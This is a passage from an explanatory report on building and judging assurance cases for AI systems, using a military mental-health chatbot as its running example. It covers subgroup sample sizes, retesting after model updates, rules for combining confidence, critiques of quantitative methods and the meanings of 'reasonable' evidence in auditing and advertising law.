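The sample of 20 people is large enough to show a serious problem, though too small for a precise estimate. The true rate could be anywhere from about 39% to 78%, but subclaim A1 requires at least 90% of disabled users to finish, and the whole interval is well below that. If the true rate among screen-reader users were 90%, a result this bad would occur about once in 2,400 studies. Searching through many subgroups will turn up some poor results by chance, but even a search through 20 of them would produce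 one this extreme less than 1% of the time.

The sample of 20 screen-reader users would not have been large enough to show there was no problem. If 19 of them had finished, their rate would have matched the average, but the confidence interval would have run from 76% to 99%. Even if all 20 had finished, the true rate could still have been as low as 86%. To support a rate of at least 90%, the developer would need 29 screen-reader users who all finish, or about 200 if 95% of them do. A random sample would have to include 4,000 service members to contain 200 screen-reader users, so recruiting them directly is much cheaper. The developer should then report these users' results separately, or weight them by the users' share of the population when calculating the overall rate.

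The eight failures may also have a single cause, such as an unlabelled button on the login page. If so, the repair could be simple, but only a new test could show that it worked. The 12 successes would also be weaker evidence about people who use other screen-reading software.

### Having a record without having an answer

Reviewers can also overlook gaps because the file looks complete. *DEMM-Bench* (Solozobov, 2026) tries to measure this mistake using the records that AI agents leave of their decisions. The task is to judge whether the records are enough to establish such things as who acted, on whose authority and under which policy. Of the 64 artificial cases, eight are complete. In the other 56, a program has removed something important or introduced a contradiction. Accepting every case that contained a log of the decision meant wrongly treating the evidence as sufficient in 48 of the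 64 cases, or 75%.

The 75% depends heavily on how many incomplete cases the benchmark contains, so it doesn't estimate how often real reviewers go wrong. A rule that accepted everything would have been wrong in 87.5% of the cases. The benchmark's correct answers also came from fixed rules, without any human judgement. Two stricter but still simple rules judged all 64 cases correctly, as did Solozobov's proposed scorer, so the benchmark doesn't show that the scorer makes better overall decisions than those rules. When classifying each property separately, the scorer was right only 56% of the time. Solozobov acknowledges most of these limits.

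The method therefore shows that a record can exist without containing the answer to the question, but it does not reliably measure how common the problem is. Its technique may be more useful than its scores. An organisation could apply it by removing one essential document from a copy of an assurance case and seeing whether its reviewers notice.

### More rigour where mistakes do more harm

Somebody has to choose an acceptable failure rate before calculating the number of trials needed. Suppose the chatbot will receive 10,000 messages a year from people in crisis. A failure rate just below 1% could mean almost 100 mishandled messages, while a rate of 1 in 10,000 would mean about one. The same 1% might be acceptable for a feature that reminds people of their appointments. The required rigour should therefore depend on what happens if the claim is false, and it can vary between claims in the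 same assurance case.

Safety standards formalise this with integrity levels. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, has four. For a system that acts only when needed, such as an emergency shutdown, level 1 requires the probability of failure each time to be below 1 in 10, and level 4 requires it to be below 1 in 10,000. By the rule of three, showing this by testing alone would take about 30 trials without a failure for level 1, 300 for level 2, 3,000 for level 3 and 30,000 for level 4.

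The standard also recommends stricter development and checking methods at higher levels. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard highly recommends statistical testing when validating level 4 software, although another part of it recognises that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. Following the recommended methods doesn't demonstrate it either. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini called it "astonishing" that users of the standard still disagreed about what those methods show about the finished system. So an assessor should treat a certificate that level 4 methods were used as evidence of careful work, not as a measurement of the failure rate.

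The UK's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service, matches evidence to risk differently. Its voluntary *Evidence standards framework for digital health technologies* (2018; current version August 2022) divides products into three tiers by their intended purpose.

| Tier | What the product does | Example | Evidence of effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
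| A | Saves money or staff time, with no direct health outcomes likely for individuals | Electronic prescribing that gives no advice on individual patients | No separate standard |
| B | Supports communication, health diaries or general health information | Mood diary | No separate standard |
| C | Informs or guides clinical decisions, diagnoses or treats | Software that helps a clinician diagnose an irregular heartbeat | Required, with the type of study depending on the purpose |

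Some of the 21 standards apply to every tier, including the requirement for evidence from real use, such as a successful pilot. For a tier C product that treats a condition, NICE also expects at least one high-quality study of the product's effects and prefers a randomised controlled trial where one is appropriate. The study should compare the product with the care patients currently receive. The evidence should leave less uncertainty where a mistake could lead to death or long-term disability.

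A chatbot that provides therapy belongs in tier C, and a developer would struggle to move it to tier B by calling it a "wellbeing companion". Tier B includes products that promote good health, but only if they give everyone the same information. Personalised guidance belongs in tier C even if it only promotes healthy living, and a chatbot that responds to what each user writes will probably give personalised guidance.

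One standard in the framework, which applies to all tiers, calls for any available data on whether users find the product acceptable, and the avatar ratings could contribute to that. A separate standard calls for evidence from products claimed to reduce inequalities, for instance by improving access for people whom services struggle to reach, that they do so. C2 resembles a claim of this kind, and a vote for Lisa would not meet that standard.

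An organisation can sometimes reduce the stakes instead of collecting more evidence. If a therapist reviews every conversation that might involve a crisis, the chatbot does less harm if it misses a warning sign, although the organisation then needs evidence that the therapist would notice the sign. NICE also describes evaluation in "silent mode", where a system runs on real local data but nobody uses its output in care. For the chatbot, human therapists could answer the messages while the organisation compares their answers with the chatbot's unseen drafts.

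### When evidence goes out of date

Evidence describes a system at the time of the test. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns against assuming that evidence from one configuration is still valid after a material change. Feakins and colleagues similarly regard safety cases as documents that developers maintain from the start of development until the system goes out of use.

Even an improvement to a system can mean that old evidence no longer supports a claim about it. Suppose the developer repairs the login button for screen-reader users and releases version 4. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a repair may introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse this could make the system. Strictly speaking, the 30,000 clean trials of version 3 don't count as trials of version 4. The developer can still use them if it supports a sideclaim that the change doesn't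 affect the behaviour those trials tested. This sideclaim is plausible for a button in conventional code, but much less plausible after the developer retrains the language model or switches to a new one, because the change could affect any answer.

The following events should trigger a retest of the chatbot.

| Event | Why the old evidence may fail | What to retest |
|---|---|---|
| A new or retrained model | Any answer could change | Crisis responses, session completion and results for each subgroup |
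| New instructions, safeguards or data sources | The tested settings no longer exist | The behaviour they affect, plus a sample of crisis responses |
| New users, such as reservists or families | The study did not include them | The main outcomes among the new users |
| A new purpose, such as treatment instead of support | The claim and the stakes have changed | The whole case |
| A change outside the chatbot, such as shorter waits for therapists | The comparison may no longer hold | The affected comparison |
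| A serious incident or a fall in performance | The claim may already be false | The failure itself and similar situations |

The change outside the chatbot is easy to miss because the developer did not make it. Subclaim A2 is that the wait for a therapist is at least two weeks longer than the wait for the chatbot. If the organisation hires more therapists, A2 could become false. A fixed review date helps to catch such changes, as well as gradual ones that never trigger an alarm.

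After an update, a sensible first step is to send the same messages to the old and new versions and examine any meaningful differences between their answers. If the differences are few and harmless, a smaller retest may be enough for low-stakes claims. For crisis responses, the new version should still complete enough trials without a failure to support the failure rate that the developer claims.

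NICE wants the company and the buyer to agree in advance how they will track performance. The plan can cover how often the algorithm will retrain, how the company will detect a decline among particular groups, and whom it will tell. NICE calls for a new evaluation when the product's intended purpose changes, such as when the company adds functions, and otherwise relies on monitoring and reporting. That seems too narrow for a chatbot built on a language model, because replacing the model can change the chatbot's behaviour more than rewording its purpose does. Monitoring is likely to become more common. The UK government will accept all 44 proposals from a recent commission on AI in healthcare, including continuous monitoring after deployment, according to pharmaphorum's *UK backs all health AI proposals in commission report* (2026).

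These triggers work only if the buyer learns about the change. Many chatbots run on another company's model, which that company may update or withdraw on its own schedule. The contract should require notice of updates and, where possible, let the buyer keep using the tested version until the retest is complete.

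## Combining pieces of evidence into a degree of confidence

A claim usually rests on several pieces of evidence, so an assessor who has judged each one still has to decide how much confidence they justify together. A second good test may add a lot of confidence or very little, depending on whether both tests could have missed the same problem. In December 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby published rules for calculating this combined confidence with simple arithmetic.

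In this method, confidence is the assessor's subjective probability that a claim is true, and doubt is the remainder, so 95% confidence leaves 5% doubt. The assessor estimates confidence in the claims directly above the evidence, then works up the argument one step at a time. At each step, the assessor combines confidence in the subclaims using a rule that fits how they relate to one another, then multiplies the result by confidence in the sideclaim.

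The choice of rule is new. Bloomfield and Rushby's earlier method treated nearly every step alike, so each added subclaim lowered the resulting confidence. Confidence in the top claim was always very low, almost regardless of the supporting argument, and they no longer recommend that method for general use.

### Four ways that subclaims can relate

Bloomfield and Rushby picture all the ways a parent claim could be false as an area, and each subclaim as covering part of it. For two subclaims, A and B, confidence in the parent claim is the area they cover together:

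```
confidence  =  conf(A) + conf(B) − overlap
```

When the evidence is diverse and independent, the assessor multiplies the doubts. Suppose engineers want to show that software contains no unreachable code. They are 95% confident of this from testing and 90% confident from static analysis, which examines the code without running it. The doubts are 5% and 10%, and their product is 0.5%, so the combined confidence is 99.5%. If the engineers are only 90% confident in the sideclaim that the two methods are diverse and independent enough, the combined confidence falls to about 89.5%.

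That is lower than the 95% from testing alone, even though the static analysis found nothing wrong. Multiplying assumes that the parent claim has no support if the sideclaim is false. This is sensible when the sideclaim covers something essential. But if the only worry is that both methods have the same blind spots, testing would still justify 95%, and the weighted average of the two possibilities (0.9 × 99.5% + 0.1 × 95%) is about 99%. An assessor should ask what support would remain if the sideclaim were false.

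When subclaims cover separate parts of the parent claim, the assessor takes a weighted sum of the confidence in each. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, one hazard alone accounts for 60% of the risk, a second alone for 30%, and all other cases, including both hazards together, for 10%. The assessor is 90%, 95% and 80% confident that the system handles these three groups, respectively, so the sum is 0.6 × 90% + 0.3 × 95% + 0.1 × 80%, or 90.5%. Multiplying by 99% confidence that the three groups are separate and complete gives 89.6%.

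If one subclaim covers everything that another covers, the assessor takes the larger confidence value. If the parent claim needs every subclaim to hold, the assessor multiplies the confidences or, more cautiously, adds the doubts. Adding the doubts gives the lowest confidence consistent with the figures, however the subclaims depend on each other.

Bloomfield and Rushby apply the rules to three subclaims held at 90%, 85% and 80%.

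| Relationship between the subclaims | Rule | Confidence in the parent claim |
|---|---|---|
| Diverse and independent support | Multiply the doubts | 99.7% |
| Complete overlap | Take the largest value | 90% |
| Separate parts, weighted 50%, 30% and 20% | Weighted sum | 86.5% |
| All must hold, each building on the last | Multiply, using 89% and 95% for the second and third, given those before | 76.1% |
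| All must hold, independently | Multiply the confidences | 61.2% |
| All must hold, dependence unknown | Add the doubts | At least 55% |

The doubt ranges from 0.3% to 45% depending on the rule, so choosing the wrong rule can cause a much larger error than misjudging one of the confidences by a few points.

In the chatbot case, C2 is divided into four subclaims, about use, cost and waiting, reach, and stigma, and is true only if all four hold. With 90% confidence in each, multiplying the confidences gives 66% for C2, and subtracting the four 10% doubts from 100% gives 60%. A weighted sum would give 90%, which is too high for C2. It would suit a different claim, such as that the chatbot will work for the next person who opens it, because each person belongs to one group of users. Even then, like any average, it could hide a group for whom the chatbot fails.

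### How overlap changes the result

Two subclaims, each held with 49% confidence, combine to 74% if they are independent. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that the true figure could be anywhere from 49%, if the subclaims overlap completely, to 98%, if they do not overlap at all. They add that subclaims are less likely to be independent when confidence in them is low.

Overlap between pieces of evidence can still matter when confidence is high. For the pair at 95% and 90%, complete overlap would reduce the combined figure only from 99.5% to 95%, but it would increase the doubt tenfold, from 0.5% to 5%. The doubt is the more important figure if the claim concerns a rare and serious harm. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest calculating the result under several assumptions about dependence and investigating further if the results differ significantly.

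Suppose a friendliness survey gives an assessor 80% confidence that service members who avoid therapists would find the chatbot friendly. A second survey, with new participants, would justify the same confidence by itself. The assessor's confidence should still stay close to 80%, because both surveys, like the fifteen avatar surveys discussed earlier, missed the people who could not log in. The second survey reduces the chance that the first result was a fluke, but adds almost nothing else. Multiplying the two 20% doubts to get 96% confidence would therefore overstate the evidence.

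The two surveys have the same blind spot even though they have no participants in common. Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, call two opinions independent if they rest on distinct bodies of information, and the surveys arguably meet that definition. A more useful test is to ask what could make both results wrong at once, such as a shared recruitment method, grader, model version or research team.

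### Why the arithmetic cannot create relevance

All these rules assume that the evidence is relevant. Suppose an assessor is 50% confident that the chatbot is accessible, then receives two irrelevant documents. Either document leaves that confidence at 50%. But if the assessor treats the two 50% figures as independent support and multiplies the doubts, the combined confidence comes out at 75%. With five such documents, it would be 97%.

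The calculation is wrong because it counts the assessor's starting point of 50% again with every document. The friendliness ratings raised the probability of accessibility only from 50% to 53%, so using them would cause nearly the same error. Two surveys entered at 53% each would give 78%.

Relevant evidence can cause a milder version of the problem. If the engineers started at 50% confidence, multiplying the doubts from their figures of 95% and 90% gives almost the same answer as multiplying likelihood ratios. But if they were already 90% confident before seeing any evidence, the static analysis added nothing, and the right answer is 95%, not the 99.5% that multiplying the doubts gives.

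Before assessors calculate a degree of confidence, Bloomfield and Rushby require them to check that each piece of evidence distinguishes a true claim from a false one, establish that the argument is logically sound, and deal with objections. An assessor who skips these steps can calculate near certainty from a large number of irrelevant surveys.

### Other methods

A Bayesian network is a diagram whose nodes are uncertain statements and whose arrows show which statements depend on which. The assessor supplies probabilities for each node, and a software tool calculates the rest. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, a test result depends on the software and on the oracle that judges its outputs, both of which depend on the specification. Correct software passes 98.5% of the time, but faulty software also passes 33% of the time, partly because the oracle is poor. Requiring good evidence beforehand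 that the specification is testable cuts the 33% to 13%.

Bloomfield and Rushby say they "plucked from the air" the probabilities in this example, but the network still shows where more evidence would help. Its main drawback is that someone has to design it, because an ordinary assurance case does not record these dependencies. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend networks for steps where the dependencies are complicated and simpler rules elsewhere.

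Dempster-Shafer theory lets an assessor leave some belief uncommitted. Someone with a poor view of a traffic light could assign some belief to "red", some to "red or yellow", and some to "any colour". Subjective logic, the related approach that Herd and colleagues use, divides an opinion into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. With *r* favourable observations and *s* unfavourable ones, the usual formulas are:

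```
belief       =  r / (r + s + 2)
disbelief    =  s / (r + s + 2)
uncertainty  =  2 / (r + s + 2)
```

With no observations, uncertainty is 1. With 49 favourable and 49 unfavourable observations, belief and disbelief are 0.49 each and uncertainty is 0.02. A single probability would normally be 50% in both cases, even though more research is needed in the first and the evidence conflicts in the second.

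Subjective logic also has different rules for independent and dependent sources. Eight favourable observations give a belief of 0.8. Adding a second set of eight raises it to 0.89 under the rule for independent sources, but leaves it at 0.8 under the averaging rule for dependent ones. The assessor still has to decide which rule applies. Bloomfield and Rushby think these methods fit assurance arguments poorly, because assessors use them to judge soundness, objections and strength all at once, and because researchers have proposed many competing rules for combining beliefs.

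A simpler approach is to count doubts. The assessor lists reasons why a claim might be false and reports how many the evidence has resolved, such as 7 out of 10. This keeps the open questions visible, but the remaining three may be the most serious. The count also depends on how the assessor divides the list. Splitting one resolved doubt into five changes the count to 11 out of 14.

Quantifying confidence also takes time. In *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases*, Diemert and Weber (2026) estimated the effort for a case with about 350 claims and items of evidence. They calculated 14 hours for a Bayesian network, 26 for a Dempster-Shafer method and 13 for their own method, *Certus* (2025), which uses verbal levels of confidence. They used a model rather than timing real assessors, and allowed an average of five minutes for each judgement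 about evidence. Checking the avatar ratings for selection, validity and sample size would take much longer than five minutes.

### Attempts to reproduce the published methods

In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016), NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway examined 12 methods. They reproduced the original examples for ten and found no worked example they could replicate for the other two. They then varied the examples to see whether the results stayed plausible, and found counterexamples for nine methods.

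In one counterexample, an argument covers 21 hazards. When the evidence about one hazard changes from favourable to strongly unfavourable, the score for how well the evidence supports the main claim falls only from 0.80 to 0.77. When Graydon and Holloway then relabel 19 of the other hazards as a single hazard, without changing the system or what anyone knows about it, the score falls to 0.08. Both results are hard to defend, since an unresolved hazard barely changed the score and a change of labels changed it greatly.

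Another method gave 89.5% confidence that a system was safe when confidence in the completeness of its hazard list was 85%. Reducing the 85% to 0.1% lowered the result only to 86.4%. A third method scored the trustworthiness of a hazard log with a questionnaire, and one item was whether there was information on the staff's competence. Graydon and Holloway imagined a log produced by two engineers with a long record of incompetence. That record counts as information, so the log could get a very high score.

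The methods also had little empirical support. Researchers had tested one on 31 master's students, but used the same experiment to set its parameters and to check its accuracy. For another, researchers had shown a presentation to 21 safety experts and asked for their opinions. Graydon and Holloway concluded that, without strong and direct evidence of accuracy, there was "no plausible justification for relying on one of these techniques" to decide which critical systems to deploy, though they did not conclude that the underlying probability theories were wrong.

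Bloomfield and Rushby reply that most of the counterexamples apply numbers to unsound arguments. In their method, an assessor would notice the unresolved hazard and stop before calculating. The assessor would also stop if the hazard list almost certainly left something out. If the assessor calculated anyway, multiplying by confidence in the sideclaim would give about 0.1%, not 86.4%.

Bloomfield and Rushby's reply about relabelling is less complete. With equal weights, two subclaims with 95% and 50% confidence average 72.5%, but splitting the stronger one into ten parts, each still at 95%, raises the average to 90.9%. They call this contrived, because the parts of a real argument are seldom arbitrary and a tenth of a test campaign would justify less confidence than the whole. Setting the weights by risk is a simpler safeguard. If the ten parts together keep the stronger subclaim's original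 half of the weight, the average stays at 72.5%.

The reply deals with most of the examples but not with the lack of empirical evidence. Graydon and Holloway proposed testing whether different assessors get similar results, whether different but acceptable arguments for the same system lead to similar results, and whether systems with higher scores have fewer accidents. Bloomfield and Rushby support their new rules with derivations and worked examples, not with tests of this kind.

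### Applying the method to a frontier AI system

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applied Bloomfield and Rushby's earlier method to part of a hypothetical safety case about cyberattacks. The claim was that a developer would need at most seven days to detect a new type of AI-enabled attack and take its system offline. This allowed one day to detect the attack, five to revise the safety case and one to shut the system down.

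They assumed confidences of 60%, 90% and 80% for the three stages, given the evidence, and between 70% and 90% for each of the four sideclaims. Multiplying all seven figures gave an overall confidence of 17%. Subtracting the sum of the doubts from 100% left zero confidence, because the doubts added up to more than 100%. To reach 95% overall, each of the seven confidences would have to be about 99.3%, and a full safety case contains many more elements.

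The newer rules do not make this argument convincing. Bloomfield and Rushby recalculated it without the sideclaim that joins the three stages and got 21.8%. They concluded that multiplying is right for this argument because each stage matters only if the previous one succeeded. A developer would have to strengthen the individual stages, for instance by adding a second, independent way of detecting attacks.

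Barrett and colleagues found that some claims are much easier to quantify than others. If an evaluation report shows that a model scored below a threshold, assessors can give that claim a probability of 1. Whether executives would shut down a profitable system within a day is a forecast, which calls for expert judgement. Claims about kinds of attack that nobody has yet imagined are even harder to quantify, because assessors cannot say how likely such attacks are or whether monitoring would detect them.

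For forecasts, they tried a version of the Delphi method, in which experts make estimates, see a summary of the group's answers and revise their own. The experts were 50 instances of GPT-4o-mini, a small, older model, playing 40 roles such as economist and policy analyst. On 100 forecasting questions with known outcomes, the panel's probabilities were better calibrated than those of the forecasting site Metaculus. The panel also assessed eight objections to the safety case. It gave seven of them a 62% to 73% chance of holding, and repeated runs gave similar answers.

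Barrett and colleagues value this reproducibility, but it does not show that the estimates are right. Fifty instances of one model share their training and probably many errors, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among 50 independent experts. Barrett and colleagues expect a mixed panel of people and models to do better.

They conclude that the calculated figures are useful for comparisons but shouldn't be trusted as absolute values. For example, refuting the objection about slow detection would raise confidence in the seven-day claim from 17% to 25%, while refuting the objection about pressure to keep the system online would raise it only to 20%. The developer could reasonably investigate the slow detection objection first, even if nobody believes the 17% figure.

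### When to use a number and when to use words

Numbers are most useful for comparing options or finding the weakest part of an argument. *CLARISSA Confidence Measures*, a set of slides on the earlier method, recommends them for these purposes and not for the overall decision. An assessor can usefully calculate the result both with and without assuming that the pieces of evidence are independent. For the two friendliness surveys, the assessor could report "80% to 96%, and probably near 80% because both missed people who could not log in".

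Numbers also help to show what a mistaken argument would cost. Suppose the chatbot mishandles 1 in 10,000 crisis messages if its safety case is right and 1 in 100 if it is wrong, and the assessor is 95% confident in the case. Using a formula that Bloomfield and Rushby recommend, the expected rate is:

```
0.95 × 0.0001  +  0.05 × 0.01  =  0.000595
```

This is about six in 10,000, and most of it comes from the 5% chance that the case is wrong. Another independent check of the case may therefore be more useful than further improving a chatbot that already appears to meet its target.

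A verbal grade with reasons is better than a percentage when the probabilities behind it would be guesses, when the main problem is whether the evidence is relevant, or when readers are likely to remember only the number. Many practitioners distrust such percentages. Before the Challenger disaster, engineers had serious concerns about how seals would perform in the cold, but managers relied on numerical risk estimates that, in Bloomfield and Rushby's account, understated the uncertainty.

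Words used to express confidence can mislead too. Bloomfield and Rushby cite the Bay of Pigs invasion, where officials interpreted "fair chance" differently. The organisation should therefore define its grades before the review and say what each one permits, such as a supervised pilot or full deployment. It should also state how grades combine. In *Certus*, for example, an assessor can specify that a parent claim gets the lowest grade among its subclaims, so several strong results can't hide a weak one.

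Barrett and colleagues suggest showing senior decision-makers the quality of the evidence, the quality of the argument and the level of expert agreement separately from any numerical confidence. A written judgement can then explain the grade. For the chatbot, a grade of "weak" might come with this explanation: "Two surveys suggest that users like the avatar, but neither included people who could not log in. We would reconsider after a trial that counts how many service members who avoid therapists can start and finish a session."

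## Judging whether reliance on the evidence is reasonable

Once evidence has been given a grade of "weak" or a confidence of 80%, somebody still has to decide whether to rely on it. People who argue about this often call evidence "reasonable", but they use the word in three ways. They may mean that the evidence is a sensible choice of support for the claim, that the people judging the case accept it, or that demanding anything better would be unfair. The chatbot's developer could defend the avatar ratings as reasonable in each sense.

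| Meaning of "reasonable" | What the developer could say | What this leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A sensible choice of support | A friendly avatar makes service members less ashamed to seek help | Whether shame keeps them away, and whether the developer had better evidence |
| Acceptable to the people judging the case | The buyer's procurement team read the study and was satisfied | Whether the team knew enough, and whether it wanted to be satisfied |
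| All that it is fair to demand | A trial would take a year and cost more than the licence | Whether the claim is true |

### A sensible choice of support

The Alan Turing Institute uses the first meaning when it asks whether EC1, the claim about the avatar vote, is "a reasonable choice" to justify C2, the claim about accessibility. Evidence must be relevant to be reasonable in this sense, but it need not be sufficient, as the two objections to EC1 showed.

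Evidence can be relevant to a claim and still be unreasonable to rely on if better evidence was available. Suppose the developer has login records showing how many of the invited service members ever opened the chatbot, but submits the avatar vote instead. The vote may be slightly relevant, because of the argument about stigma, but it is a poor choice because the login records bear directly on access. An assessor should therefore ask what other evidence the developer had or could easily have collected.

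It can also be reasonable to act on evidence that falls well short of proof. Even 20 successes among 20 screen-reader users can't establish a completion rate of 90%, but they could justify running a larger study. Whether it is reasonable to rely on such a pilot depends on the decision the buyer has to make.

### Acceptance by the people judging the case

In *Ethical Assurance*, Burr and Leslie treat an assurance case as an exchange of reasons, much like arguing before a judge or jury. In their view, whether a document counts as evidence depends on whether its recipient judges that it supports a reasonable inference. The audience also affects how much the developer has to document, since an internal team may take a colleague's word for something that an outside auditor would want in writing. In the Alan Turing Institute's later, more cautious account, the validity of a claim depends only "in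 part" on whether the evaluators accept it.

This view is right that an assurance case should give somebody else grounds for confidence, and a technically perfect report that the buyer can't follow does not do that. But acceptance is a fact about the recipient, so service members are no more likely to get care if a procurement team accepts the avatar ratings than if it rejects them.

An ill-informed recipient may accept poor evidence because nobody told them about the people who never managed to log in. A recipient with a stake in the launch may accept it because the date is already public. Burr and Leslie's wording gives some protection because it requires the inference to be reasonable. But this means the recipient's judgement alone can't settle the matter, and we still need a way to tell which inferences are reasonable. Their work and the Institute's suggest three answers.

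The first is to keep the case open to challenge. Burr and Leslie cite the philosopher Onora O'Neill's argument that a society in which people can place trust needs ways to "actively check one another's claims". They want developers to treat an assurance case as a living document that stakeholders can question, because exposing the argument makes its gaps easier to find. They recognise that intellectual property rights can keep evidence secret, that outsiders may lack the technical knowledge to assess it, and that a company can overwhelm reviewers with documents at the last minute. For evidence that must stay confidential, they suggest independent auditors and versions of the case with different levels of detail.

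Opening a case to scrutiny therefore helps only if somebody examines it. If nobody has objected to a 900-page case, it may be because nobody finished reading it. An assessor who hears that a case has survived scrutiny should find out who tried to refute it, how long they had and what material they could see.

Another reply is to include affected users among the judges. Service members know things about barracks, commanders and shared phones that the developer and the buyer may not think of, so they are especially well placed to judge whether the claim covers what matters to them. They are not necessarily better at judging whether a sample is large enough. A panel recruited through the chatbot would also again leave out everyone who couldn't open it.

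Users may also rely on someone else's judgement. In the Institute's example of the betting company, workshop participants prefer plain-language explanations, but trust them more when they know a professional auditor has validated them. This is sensible, but the users' acceptance adds little to the assurance case if the auditor was careless.

The remaining option is to rely on shared standards. Courts have rules of evidence, and scientists have procedures such as peer review and randomised trials. The Institute expects similar standards to develop in digital mental healthcare. A standard limits what an individual buyer can accept, and it is more trustworthy if the people who wrote it did not yet know which product it would favour. But the group that agreed on it could still be mistaken or have interests of its own.

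These replies make acceptance more informative, but not decisive. They support the definition given at the start, which depends on whether a competent and properly informed assessor *could* accept the evidence, not on whether the present one does. Actual acceptance is then a clue, and a stronger one if the people who accepted the evidence understood it and had nothing to gain from accepting it.

### Argument patterns as a store of agreement

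Argument patterns, which are reusable templates, are one way to record such standards and may also indicate suitable evidence. A developer can then start from earlier discussions instead of inventing an argument, and a buyer can see where the developer has departed from them.

The Alan Turing Institute's *Developing Trustworthy Assurance* presents two patterns for digital mental health technologies, one for fairness and one for explainability. The team developed them by combining the main themes from stakeholder workshops with existing guidance. It drew part of the explainability pattern from advice it had written with the Information Commissioner's Office, and part from Ward and Habli's interpretability pattern.

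| Pattern | Main arguments |
|---|---|
| Fairness | Bias mitigation; non-exclusion; non-discrimination; equitable impact |
| Explainability | Transparency and accountability; responsible project governance; informed and autonomous decision-making; sustainable impact |

Workshop participants with experience of using these technologies considered funding and conflicts of interest important for trust, so the explainability pattern recommends a statement about both. Participants also worried that any definition of a "good" outcome would overlook how much recovery differs from person to person. A template written only by engineers might well have omitted both points.

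The non-exclusion argument applies most directly to the chatbot. It concerns whether design choices exclude people with additional accessibility needs, and whether some users of a public health service will have to settle for an inferior alternative. A friendly avatar is not evidence on either point. Under the equitable impact argument, benefits can also fade, so they need to be monitored over time, which a single survey after the first session could not do.

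Burr and Leslie think patterns have more legitimacy when they come from actual cases or from discussion with stakeholders than when an authority imposes them. If several assurance cases for the same goal converge on one structure, Burr and Leslie would take this as reasonable grounds for thinking the structure reliable. That seems too generous. Suppose five chatbot developers submit satisfaction ratings as proof of accessibility, partly because they have copied one another, and five buyers accept them. The convergence shows only what buyers accepted. To find out whether the structure is reliable, somebody would have to check whether people could use the chatbots.

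Patterns can also turn into checklists. The Institute warns against using them this way and says that the claims in its fairness pattern, even taken together, are not sufficient to establish fairness. Developers should adjust the pattern to the setting. For example, its claims about user autonomy may not suit the care of someone with severe psychosis. But a template with empty boxes encourages people to fill them. Burr and Leslie cite the official review of the safety case for a British Nimrod aircraft lost in 2006. The review found that drawing up the case had become "essentially a paperwork and 'tick-box' exercise".

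A buyer can make this less likely by asking the developer to explain why each borrowed claim applies to the product and what the pattern leaves out. If the explanation for the chatbot could equally describe a meditation app, that would suggest nobody had thought about service members.

### What it is fair to demand

The third meaning of "reasonable" concerns the demand for evidence. The developer might object that comparing bases for six months, as subclaim A3 on reach requires, would be too expensive for a small company, and that withholding support from people in distress to create a comparison group would be unethical. Burr and Leslie acknowledge that small businesses and public bodies often lack staff and money, and suggest that a very low-risk project may need only a documented process of reflection.

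These can be good reasons not to demand a particular study, but they don't make A3 any more likely to be true. If the buyer waives the study, it still lacks the evidence needed to treat A3 as established.

There is often a fairer way to get the information. The organisation could introduce the chatbot at its bases in random order until every base has it, keeping ordinary care available everywhere. During the rollout, it could compare the bases that have the chatbot with those still waiting for it. If this is impractical too, the developer can make a weaker claim, or the buyer can run a supervised pilot and record that the effect on access is unknown.

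### What auditors mean by reasonable assurance

Financial auditors have worked on this problem for much longer than AI assessors. International auditing standards require them to obtain "sufficient appropriate" evidence. *Sufficient* refers to quantity and *appropriate* to quality (relevance and reliability). Under these standards, more evidence may not make up for poor quality. The fifteen friendliness surveys are an example, since they all missed the same people.

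Under the auditing standards, auditors have to work within a reasonable time and budget, but difficulty, time or expense alone doesn't justify skipping a procedure that has no alternative or accepting unpersuasive evidence. If auditors can't get the evidence they need, they have to qualify their opinion or, in serious cases, decline to give one. An AI assessor could do the same and write "we could not determine whether the chatbot reaches people who avoid therapists" instead of choosing between a pass and a fail.

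Auditors also distinguish two levels of assurance. *Reasonable assurance* is high but not absolute. For *limited assurance*, the auditor does less work and accepts a greater risk of missing a serious error. In a reasonable-assurance report, the auditor gives a positive opinion, for example that a company's statement is correct in all material respects. In a limited-assurance report, the auditor typically states that nothing has come to their attention to suggest otherwise. The international standard ISAE 3000 extends the two levels to matters other than historical financial information, so they could in principle apply to a developer's statement about an AI system.

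An assessor who spends two days reading the developer's file could honestly report finding nothing to suggest that the chatbot is inaccessible, because the file contains nothing about the people who failed to log in. A buyer would be wrong to read this as a finding that the chatbot is accessible. The report should state the level of assurance and list the procedures the assessor followed, including whether anyone contacted non-users.

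The comparison has limits. Auditors judge accounts against detailed accounting rules, while the meaning of "accessible" may still be in dispute when an assessor starts work. Auditing also has the problem of interested parties, since companies normally pay their own auditors, which is why the profession has rules on independence.

### A reasonable basis in advertising law

American advertising law makes the company making a claim responsible for supporting it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, assumes that consumers expect an advertiser to have a "reasonable basis" for what it says. The advertiser needs this basis before making the claim, so a company that advertises first and tests later can break the law even if the tests support the claim.

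How much support is enough depends on the benefits and costs of substantiating the claim. The FTC set out the main factors in a case about a Pfizer sunburn treatment:

- the type of claim and the type of product
- the benefits if the claim is true and the consequences if it is false
- how easily the company could develop the evidence
- how much evidence experts in the field would consider reasonable

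This test uses all three meanings of "reasonable". The type of claim affects which evidence is a sensible choice, the experts provide an informed audience, and the ease of getting evidence affects what it is fair to demand. Unlike the auditing standards, the test counts cost directly, but weighs it against the harm that a false claim would do. The customer's own acceptance is not a factor, which is sensible because the rule is meant to protect customers who can't check the claim themselves.

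An advertisement can also raise the amount of evidence required. If it states or implies that the company has a certain kind of support, the company must have it. For example, an accuracy figure given to one decimal place suggests that somebody measured the accuracy.

### The accessiBe case

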